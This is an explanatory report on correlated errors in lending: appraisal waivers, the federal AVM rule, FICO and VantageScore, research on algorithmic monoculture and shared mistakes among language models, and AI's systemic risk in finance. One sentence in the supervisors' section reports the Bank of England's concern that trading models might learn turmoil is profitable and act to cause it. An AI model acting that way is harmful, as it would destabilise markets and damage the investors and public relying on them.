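Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use their automated underwriting systems to decide which loans need no appraisal. The lender enters a value for the home, the software compares it with the company's data, and if the result is acceptable, the company takes the lender's value. Fannie Mae stopped calling this an "appraisal waiver" in September 2025 and now calls it "value acceptance", partly to avoid implying that an appraisal is the default.

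The two companies began in 2017 with some refinancings by owners who had at least 20% equity, then added some home purchases. About three dozen appraisers' groups asked Congress to stop them, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *Appraisal Groups Tell Congress to Make GSEs Do Away With Waivers* (2017) reported. Use peaked in the refinancing boom. Nearly half of the two companies' loans had waivers in March 2021, against 16% in June 2025, according to figures quoted by the Appraisal Institute (2025), the appraisers' professional body. By early 2026 these were the shares for home purchases, again from the Appraisal Institute (2026):

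| Purchase loans, February 2026 | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional appraisal | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| No appraisal | 19.9% | 11.4% |
| No appraisal, but someone collects data on the property | 2.5% | 2.9% |

In early 2025 the highest loan-to-value (LTV) ratio for a purchase without an appraisal rose from 80% to 90%, according to Independent Banker's *FHFA updates enable faster, fairer mortgages*. By March 2026 about 9% of the higher-leverage loans had appraisal waivers, up from about 2% a year earlier, the Appraisal Institute (2026) reported. Smaller down payments give lenders less protection against valuation errors. If the accepted values have a typical error of 10%, about 2% of loans at 80% LTV exceed the home's true worth from the start, compared with about 16% at 90% LTV. The figures for purchases are probably lower, since the contract price is some evidence of value.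 Loans above 80% LTV also normally carry mortgage insurance.

Supporters point first to cost. Fannie Mae estimates that its appraisal alternatives have saved borrowers $3 billion on 5.34 million loans since 2018, or about $550 each, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Purchase Volume Jumps 33% In Second Quarter*. The Appraisal Institute, whose members lose work to waivers, objects that some of these loans still involved a separate charge for collecting property data, and that Fannie Mae does not disclose whether it deducted those charges. Waivers also remove the appraiser whom a loan officer could pressure, but the officer can still enter an optimistic value for a refinancing, which only has to pass the software's plausibility check.

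The critics' best argument is that nobody may have looked inside the house. Fannie Mae requires a lender that knows of a disqualifying problem to order an appraisal, but a lender that never visits will not know about a rotten floor. Models may also reproduce past bias. If buyers once paid 10% less for homes in a Black neighbourhood because of who lived there, a model that updates old sale prices will start from the lower figure. The Zestimate has also tended to be less accurate in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones, according to *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*. Yu's results, however, suggest that relying on the Zestimate might reduce racial disparities by giving people less biased information than they would otherwise use.

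There is little evidence on how appraisal waivers affect defaults. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that AVMs and appraisals ranked refinancings by risk about equally well, which supports waivers, but every loan they studied had an appraisal. A simple comparison of default rates would make waivers look safer than they are, because they go mainly to safer loans, as Working RE's *2026 Market Update* notes. A fair test would compare loans with similar credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, and would need to include a period of falling prices.

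A new report format, mandatory for appraisers from November 2, 2026, may also lead lenders to depend on waivers. Before the deadline, McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reported that some lenders were counting on waivers to avoid higher fees and delays as an ageing pool of appraisers shrank. Each skipped appraisal also leaves the two companies without a fresh description of that house, which may make later estimates worse.

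### The federal rule on valuation models

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told regulators to set quality standards for AVMs. Six agencies issued the final rule in August 2024, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. It applies to companies that make mortgages or issue mortgage securities and that use an AVM to value a borrower's main home in a credit or securitization decision. It therefore reaches independent mortgage companies, which the 2005 guidance on home-equity lending did not cover. Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) lists five things that a company's policies and controls must do:

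1. ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
2. protect against the manipulation of data
3. seek to avoid conflicts of interest
4. require random sample testing and reviews
5. comply with laws against discrimination.

The rule is in force, and Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) warned companies that might not realise it applied to them. Each company writes its own policies, which makes sense because the models differ so much, but two lenders can both comply while accepting very different errors.

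The first four requirements would have helped with several faults of the boom years, such as vendors' vague confidence scores and lenders who ran several models and kept the highest value. But they cover each company's model separately, so a hundred lenders could use the same AVM, test it properly against recent sales, and all be wrong when prices fell.

### A second credit score

Regulators have also tried to end the mortgage market's dependence on a single credit score. Until 2026, lenders selling loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to use versions of the FICO score that the industry now calls Classic FICO. A 2018 law required FHFA, the two companies' regulator, to set up a process for approving other scoring models. In 2022 FHFA approved a newer FICO model called 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company that the three credit bureaus (Experian, Equifax and TransUnion) own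 jointly. Both models use rental payments, where a bureau has them, and trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | About 50 lenders begin using VantageScore 4.0 |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders may use it |
| October 2026 | Both scores have the same fees |
| December 2027 (target) | First FICO 10T loans |
| September 2028 (target) | FICO 10T open to all lenders, and Classic FICO retired |

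The dates come from a credit-report vendor's timeline, Certified Credit's *VantageScore 4.0 Updates & Implementation* (2026), and from Baynes (2026), *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*. According to VantageScore's own figures, reported by Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, lenders used its score for more than 20% of the mortgages securitized in October, up from 5% in September. So most loans still relied on Classic FICO, which remains the only score that Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) allows for manually underwritten loans.

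Competition may well lower the price of a credit score. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, says the price of a FICO score has risen by 1,800% since 2020. A second score is less likely to reduce correlated error, because both formulas use the same three bureaus' files, and neither can account for a debt missing from them.

FICO and VantageScore can give the same borrower different scores. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) quotes an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, who had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. In *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026), a loan originator says that people with long credit histories tend to score lower on VantageScore. The two models must therefore make at least some different errors, and a lender could reduce these errors by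 averaging the scores.

FHFA's earlier plan would have required lenders to obtain both new scores, according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. In July 2025 the agency instead let lenders choose one. Suppose each score has a typical error of 20 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the two would have a typical error of about 17 points. But if lenders see both and submit the higher one, the submitted score will be about 8 points too high on average. Regulators warned in 2005 about the same practice with home valuations, which they called "value shopping". United Wholesale Mortgage's credit reports show brokers both scores automatically.

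At first Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac allowed for the difference by pricing a VantageScore as if it were about 20 points lower. They dropped that adjustment on October 1, and VantageScore's share quadrupled that month. Some of the higher scores will be right, since a borrower with years of rent payments may be safer than a 642 suggests. Comparing defaults among borrowers with the same number on each score would test this. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have released past scores for that purpose, but those for FICO 10T cover loans from April 2013 to September 2025, a period without a long national fall in house prices. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that in June 2026 investors were still working out how the new scores compared with Classic FICO, and some in the market were setting interim rating policies until they had more data.

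A second score does not help lenders forecast how many borrowers will default in a downturn, because it too only ranks them. FHFA is also considering letting lenders use reports from two bureaus, or even one, instead of three. That would cut costs but give lenders less independent data on each borrower. Analysts at Bank of America Securities found that using two bureaus raises borrowers' scores whichever model the lender chooses (Finkelstein, 2026, *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*).

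## Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Two credit scores that draw on the same bureau files are likely to share some errors. AI models raise the same concern on a larger scale, because a few companies supply models to many users and train them on overlapping data. When many decision makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Since 2021 they have studied when this does harm and how alike the models' mistakes are.

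### Two firms and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. The usual worry is that such an algorithm works well until conditions change and then fails everywhere at once.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own judge or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either judge but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

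Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to the firm that hires them. One standard formula for imperfect rankings, the Mallows model, makes the probability of a ranking proportional to

φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is the accuracy of the judge or algorithm. If φ is 2, each wrongly ordered pair halves the probability, and a judge puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. An algorithm with a φ of 2.15 does so 59.5% of the time. On average, the firms get hires worth:

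| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judges | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only firm A uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.15 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.17 | 6.17 |

Firm A does better with the algorithm whether firm B uses it (6.17 versus 6.15) or not (6.36 versus 6.21). The same is true of firm B, so both adopt it and end up with 6.17 instead of the 6.21 they would get if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

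The firm that hires second bears the loss. When both firms switch from their own judges to the shared algorithm, the average value of the first hire rises from 7.14 to 7.33. But the second firm must then take the algorithm's next choice, so the average value of the second hire falls from 5.27 to 5.00.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for judges of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold:

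1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in a ranking is better on average than the second.
2. The firm that hires second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other plausible models do not. Under the Plackett–Luce model, for example, a firm loses nothing by copying its competitor's ranking. With 15 candidates and extreme errors more common than in a bell curve, a firm can even do better by copying than by using an equally accurate independent judge.

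The algorithm must also be only slightly better than the judges. In the example, the firms are worse off only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm would not adopt the algorithm if its competitor already had, and above it, both firms gain from sharing it.

The losses in these examples are small, under 1% here and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases. In another, with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a proof that firms free to choose their method achieve at least half of the best possible total. That is a weak guarantee,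 but they add that the loss is usually much smaller.

### Failed by every system

The average quality of hires does not show who gets rejected. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. They measure it as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

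Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of good candidates are rejected by all three, and H is 1. If they all reject the same people, that share is 20% and H is 25. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so checking employers one at a time would not reveal the difference. The federal rule on home valuation models checks lenders this way.

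Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models trained on the same data are more likely to fail the same people. Using German loan contracts and a large US census survey, they trained groups of models either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, even though both kinds of group had nearly identical error rates, but some comparisons showed no difference.

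Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and used as the base for many applications, and the results for them were mixed. On face images, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model, possibly because the foundation model's much broader training data kept the finished models from picking up quirks of the small face dataset. Among models built on a foundation model, those that kept it unchanged shared more failures than those that fully retrained it.

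Commercial systems also fail together. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used an audit of products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three competing systems for each task and eleven datasets. These are three of the datasets, with the rate expected from independent errors worked out from the systems' error rates:

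| Task (dataset) | Error rate of the best system | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

In all eleven datasets, all three systems got the same item wrong more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Updates did little to reduce these shared errors. When Amazon improved its sentiment system between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 303 errors in the WAIMAI dataset, all on items that at least one competitor had already gotten right. On average, only 10% of a system's corrections were on items that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

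The datasets consist of images, recordings and text, which stand in for people who depend on such systems. One test, on photographs of skin conditions, was closer to a real decision. In it, dermatologists were right or wrong together more often than the AI models were. But the models' results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, and the doctors showed no such difference.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

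Large language models give a more direct test, because hundreds of them have answered the same multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took every pair of models on two public leaderboards and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
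|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The chance rate on Helm is a third because each question has three wrong answers. Most questions on Hugging Face have nine.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, rising to 74% when each model was one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face the rise was smaller, from 40% to 45%.

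Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, so anyone who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two models.

Kim and colleagues also tested the common practice of using one language model to grade another. The grader consistently overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

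These models are much weaker than those in use at the end of 2026. If the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds, newer models make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common.

### How much agreement to expect

Two models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of getting any other question right. Both will then be wrong on 8% of questions, which gives an H of 2, even though neither model's errors on the hard questions depend on the other's.

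Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the data that Kim and colleagues had used with a baseline that allows for this. Two of the three were revisiting their own earlier findings, since Garg worked on Kim's study and Raghavan on the hiring model. Their baseline comes from the statistics of school testing:

P(correct) = Φ(a·θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so that a tempting wrong answer could count as a hard item. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, it shrank but did not disappear.

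The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors looked unrelated. When they added models from other companies, they found that the OpenAI models shared errors. The method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if every model in the sample has the same weakness, it counts the questions that expose the weakness as hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of shared errors look independent.

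They therefore do not claim that the models on HELM are independent. The models may be too similar for the method to tell whether they are. The evidence from Hugging Face is clearer, because the models there fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their strengths.

Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of their baseline because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. They found that people had no trouble labelling the faces that all three commercial systems got wrong. If every model tends to give the same wrong answer because they all learned from the same text, the question's apparent difficulty is part of the shared error.

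The choice of baseline matters most for deciding on a remedy. Using a model trained on different data should help if models fail together because they share training data, but it will not help if the questions are hard for any model. A lender's immediate risk is the same in both cases, because the typical error of an average of the models' estimates depends on how correlated their errors are, whatever the cause.

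### Forecasts of real events

The judgments that lenders and investors need are more like forecasts than answers to exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts is about as useful as having 1.2 independent models.

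This figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes of judgment, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and every model faces the same outcome. If two people forecast coin tosses and each independently misjudges the 50% chance by about 10 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, because the result of each toss is a much larger part of both errors than the misjudgment.

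Other results are better evidence that the models share a fault. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also much less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users, so their forecasts left out something that people had noticed.

Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to those users. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the users' combined forecast moved towards the models' answers over the following months, but it also moved towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the users moved an estimated 0.23 points towards the models for every 10-point gap between their forecast and the models', which was not statistically significant.

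The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, so they only approximate the advice a user could have got from ChatGPT in early 2023. And Metaculus users are skilled forecasters, who are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

Before ChatGPT, the users' own errors varied across five subject areas in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, a model trained on what people wrote about housing in 2005 might well have repeated the common view that prices were unlikely to fall nationally.

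### Training models that rarely fail together

If shared data causes shared errors, training methods may still be able to reduce them. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyzed mathematically whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that seldom all misjudge the same person.

The answer depends on why a model makes a mistake. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's parameters. If those choices cause most of the errors, a developer can train several models on the same data with fresh random choices, and they will seldom all fail the same person. Cohen and colleagues prove this for training methods that are stable, meaning that with the same random choices and a new dataset from the same source, they almost always reach the same decision about a given person. With k models, the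 probability that all of them misjudge a person is then at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

where q is the probability that a single model misjudges that person and ρ is the probability that a new dataset changes the decision. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, the limit for five models is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Using the same model five times would leave it at 10%. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the datasets that a developer might have drawn.

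Fresh random choices do not help if the data leaves something out. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays reliably but looks risky on paper. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on it may reject the whole group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people. Many default models before 2008 had a similar gap because they relied on recent data that included no national fall in house prices.

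The stable training methods need much more data than ordinary ones, so Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of training each model on separate data when only a few are needed. Under some assumptions, even when the dataset is fixed, two models trained on half the data each are less likely to fail together than one model trained on all of it and used twice. The results cover yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave models built on a shared foundation model to future work.

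### Whether sharing shuts more people out

To see how shared errors might affect job seekers, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been 0.3% if 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, and 75% if all the firms had used the same model. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

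Hedden and Raghavan argue that counting interviews makes a shared algorithm look worse than it is, because what matters is who gets a job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When they share one, the runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice at the next. With separate algorithms, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job if the firms all have different favorites.

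Kim and colleagues' second simulation, in which 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, supports part of this argument. The applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates had offers from every firm and could choose. But the firms did worse, since the best applicants were less likely to be hired. The firms did best with the latest models from five different companies, even though those models shared more errors than randomly selected models did.

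Even if sharing an algorithm leaves the same number of people without jobs, it can change who they are. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, studied groups that do equally well at each college or employer but differ in how closely a person's scores agree across them. Suppose a quarter of each group passes the cutoff at each of two colleges. About 56% of a group misses both cutoffs if each person's two scores are independent, compared with 75% if they are identical. Hedden and Raghavan reply that nobody knows in advance whether a shared algorithm would be more biased against a group than a mixture of algorithms would, and that bias is easier to find and fix in a single algorithm.

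Their argument depends on the number of places being fixed, which is more realistic for jobs than for loans. They suggest that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend, but subprime lending tripled between 2001 and 2006. A rule that many lenders share can change how many loans they make in total, as Freddie Mac's underwriting software did in the 1990s.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent judgments can bring more information to a decision than one algorithm does. They propose combining the separate algorithms into one that averages their scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared such an average hired slightly better people than firms with separate algorithms, and both did better than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building a combined algorithm may be impractical. Whoever combined the scores would also need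 a reason to average them instead of keeping the highest, as happens in value shopping.

They also doubt that separate algorithms are as independent as the models assume. They expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm will gain an advantage if it finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. This would require firms to notice what they are missing, and Kleinberg and Raghavan warned that the losses can be hard to see.

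The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most convincing is that sharing a record can stop everyone from learning. If a good candidate gets a few bad early reviews and every employer relies on the same record, nobody hires that person again, so there is no new evidence. If employers kept separate records, some would probably have better early reviews of the candidate. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over enough decisions, people who share one record are more likely to end up wrong about which option is best. They reply that large platforms such as Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately try out uncertain options, and that a little variety in what users want can have the same effect.

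Their conclusion that monoculture "may not be such a bad thing after all" rests mainly on hiring, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Their measures also add up the quality of individual decisions, so they don't capture whether the mistakes all come at once, which matters a great deal to a lender that has borrowed heavily. A bank whose capital is 5% of its assets can survive losing 1% of those assets every year for ten years if it earns the money back each time, but a single loss of 10% would wipe it out.

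## Shared AI models in finance and lending

A shared model can cause one large loss of that kind only if many firms use it for decisions that put their own money at risk. Most financial firms now use AI, but supervisors' surveys suggest they use it mainly for other work.

### Where financial firms use AI

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of UK financial firms already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, according to Treasury Today (2025). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that some 72% of firms used AI or planned to use it to improve internal processes, 64% to detect fraud, and 62% each for customer support and cybersecurity. About half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used.

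These percentages count firms, so a bank that searches its manuals with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets a model set credit limits. The Bank of England described AI in credit risk management as still at an early stage overall, although some lenders used decision-tree models to screen and score applicants and price their loans. Insurers already used AI widely to set prices.

Use has grown since then. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, reports in its June 2026 consultation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that several banks have models that approve or decline credit card and car loans. Banks remain more cautious about delegating other core decisions to AI, and the board found little evidence of generative AI trading on its own.

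Lenders have also begun using language models to prepare loan decisions. One of the board's case studies describes a regional bank whose assistant extracts figures from small businesses' documents and drafts the credit proposal for a human approver. It cut drafting time from more than a day to 15 minutes and extracted the financial data with over 80% accuracy. That is not very accurate for lending, because a tool that reads each figure correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all the figures right in only 33% of mortgage files with five important figures. The approver can catch mistakes, but a tool shared by many lenders would misread the same kinds of document at all of them, and the errors could end up in the loan tapes that investors rely on.

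A mortgage lender would need to test such a tool for more than accuracy. To look for bias, it could submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or neighbourhood. It could then reword the instructions to see which decisions change. Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applications under each wording, but the new wording moves 60 applicants from approval to rejection and 60 the other way. The approval rate stays at 70%, but 12% of the decisions depend on the wording. Having a second language model review the decisions would be a weaker check, because the two models may share errors.

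The lender would also have to repeat these tests because suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice, as the Financial Stability Board warns. If hundreds of lenders use the same supplier's model, one update changes decisions at all of them at once, much as a change to Fannie Mae's underwriting software did.

The board describes the supply of cloud computing, hardware and foundation models as highly concentrated, and some companies sell more than one of these. Open-source models give firms more choice of supplier. But the Bank of England points out that many firms could build on the same open-source component and inherit the same hidden error, so a market with many suppliers can still have few independent models.

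### What supervisors have warned about

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, describes two ways that shared models could cause systemic losses. In lending, a common flaw could lead many banks to underprice the same risk and then take losses at the same time, which the committee compares to the collective mispricing before 2008. In trading, firms that use the same few models or datasets could take increasingly similar positions. If they had borrowed to do so, a shock could force them all to sell at once. The committee also says trading models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely.

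The committee describes all of this as possible, but supervisors have little data with which to check. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation about how they track AI. Few collected data on market correlations linked to AI. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Even basic categories were unreliable, because some firms that modified a purchased model called it "third-party" and others called it "internally developed". A lack of recorded harm is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

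The board's June 2026 consultation repeats the warning that shared models, data or infrastructure can lead firms to behave alike and deepen a market fall. It does not estimate the size of this effect.

In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns mainly that optimism about AI has fuelled large investments that may not be sustainable and has kept finance easy to obtain. This risk is correlated even without a shared model, because banks with entirely different software would lose money together if they had all lent to AI companies that could not repay.

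### An estimate from 99.5 million holdings

The largest attempt to put a number on the risk comes from Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. Their model has a simple core:

r = φρβ / λ

M = 1 / (1 − r)

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how closely their signals agree, β is how strongly prices feed back into the fundamentals that the AI systems forecast, and λ is how far an order moves the price. M is the factor by which the feedback multiplies a loss. If a shock costs investors 10% and r is 0.2, the first round of reactions adds 2 percentage points, the next adds 0.4, and the total loss reaches 12.5%.

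Meng and Chen used 99.5 million entries from the quarterly holdings reports that 10,957 investment managers filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2013 to 2024. They put φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60, β at 0.28, and r between 0.15 and 0.35. With these values, severe losses are 18% to 54% larger, so a 20% loss would become a 24% to 31% loss.

These extra losses were calculated with the formula rather than observed, and each input is open to question. The filings list a manager's holdings but not whether AI chose them, so Meng and Chen inferred the rate of AI adoption from how much portfolios had converged. Portfolios also converge when more money tracks an index or when a few technology companies grow to dominate the market, so a measure of AI use based on convergence cannot show that AI caused it. Meng and Chen estimated β from how slowly gaps between prices and fundamentals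 close, but gaps can close slowly for many reasons. They acknowledge that a causal estimate would need an outside event that disrupted AI predictions.

The three central estimates multiply to only 0.118. Getting an r of 0.15 to 0.35 from them requires a λ of about 0.78 to 0.34. Much of the range therefore depends on the price impact. With a λ of 1, the extra loss would be 13%.

Meng and Chen write that AI adoption erodes market depth, the market's capacity to absorb orders without large price moves. But in their equations, λ, which measures how much each order moves the price, falls as adoption spreads, so the market becomes deeper. Their risk measure accelerates because they divide by this shrinking number.

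The study tries to address the problem of what causes adoption with an instrumental variable, a factor meant to affect the outcome only by changing AI use. The instrument combines each manager's earlier openness to technology with the convergence of other managers' holdings. A standard test of whether it predicts adoption gives an F statistic of 22.7, above the usual threshold of 10, but cannot establish that the instrument affects the outcome only through AI use. Managers who are open to technology may also like technology shares, and buying them would have made their portfolios more like everyone else's in those years.

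Meng and Chen also test a prediction of their account. If AI users share errors all the time, the spread of returns among them should be about the same in calm and stressed markets. Under stress, the spread was 1.08 times as wide among AI users, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and 1.41 times as wide among other managers. This fits their account better than one in which funds with different debts sell at different speeds. But if managers were placed in the AI group because their holdings were similar, their returns would stay close together under almost any explanation. The data also contain few crises. The study gives a reason to collect direct data on AI use, but its estimate of 18% to 54% depends too much on assumptions to guide capital rules.

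### Simulated depositors and shippers

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations for the European Central Bank to compare language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action yields the highest reward. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run, in which each participant pulls out because others might. The language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Anand and colleagues conclude that the design of the AI is itself a source of instability, since the two kinds behaved differently despite having the same goals in the same environment.

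That result counts against a general claim that language models herd, but other evidence supports the claim. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, whereas people's choices diverged.

Their own simulation modeled how a market responds to such choices. Fifty shippers, each run by a commercial model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, chose among 20 trucking carriers every day for 30 simulated days. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. On the first day, the OpenAI agents sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier, which was also the most common choice of the Anthropic and Google models.

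No carrier could serve that many shippers. The average load was 16 tons, so 38 requests came to about 600 tons, and the largest carriers could take only 70 tons a day. Each day in the simulation, a carrier divided the gap between demand and capacity by its capacity, then raised its price by 10% of the result. Even a 70-ton carrier facing 600 tons would raise its price by about three-quarters in one day. Shippers then tried cheap new carriers that had no ratings, and these carriers built up accurate ratings within the 30 days.

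How much of the first day's concentration lasted therefore depended on the market's rules. Telling shippers how much room each carrier had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, the benefit left to them after costs. Mixing models from the three companies, shuffling the order of the list and showing which carriers were popular had no clear effect. Showing shippers 15 carriers instead of 10 sharply raised concentration for two of the three companies' models, but not for Anthropic's.

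In Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, a carrier's quality affected its reviews but not whether a load arrived, so a popular carrier could not turn out to be a disastrous choice. Their result concerns crowding and gives little information about what happens when everyone buys the same bad asset, which did the most damage before 2008.

### Prices, regulation and human choice as limits

Sceptics can still reasonably argue from the freight market that crowding tends to correct itself, because when everybody wants the same thing it becomes expensive and some people choose something else. In financial markets, an investor who finds a mistake shared by everyone else's models can profit by betting against it. The Bank of England says better data could help firms avoid being caught out by price moves. It also cites the Financial Stability Board's view that AI could help investment managers tailor portfolios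 to each client, which would make holdings less alike. Meng and Chen accept that AI can improve prices when adoption is moderate or signals differ.

Higher prices correct crowding only if people respond by going elsewhere. In the housing boom, higher sale prices let the next buyer borrow more, and in the bust, falling bond prices forced indebted banks to sell. An investor who spots a shared mistake also needs enough money to wait until prices adjust. Self-correction is therefore more plausible for freight contracts, or for shares bought without debt, than for mortgages and bonds bought with borrowed money.

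Regulation restrains firms, but it can also make them more alike. British rules make named senior managers personally accountable, market-abuse law applies whether a person or a model places the order, and existing rules on model risk require checks at each firm. Before 2008, however, rules that relied on credit ratings pushed many investors towards the same securities.

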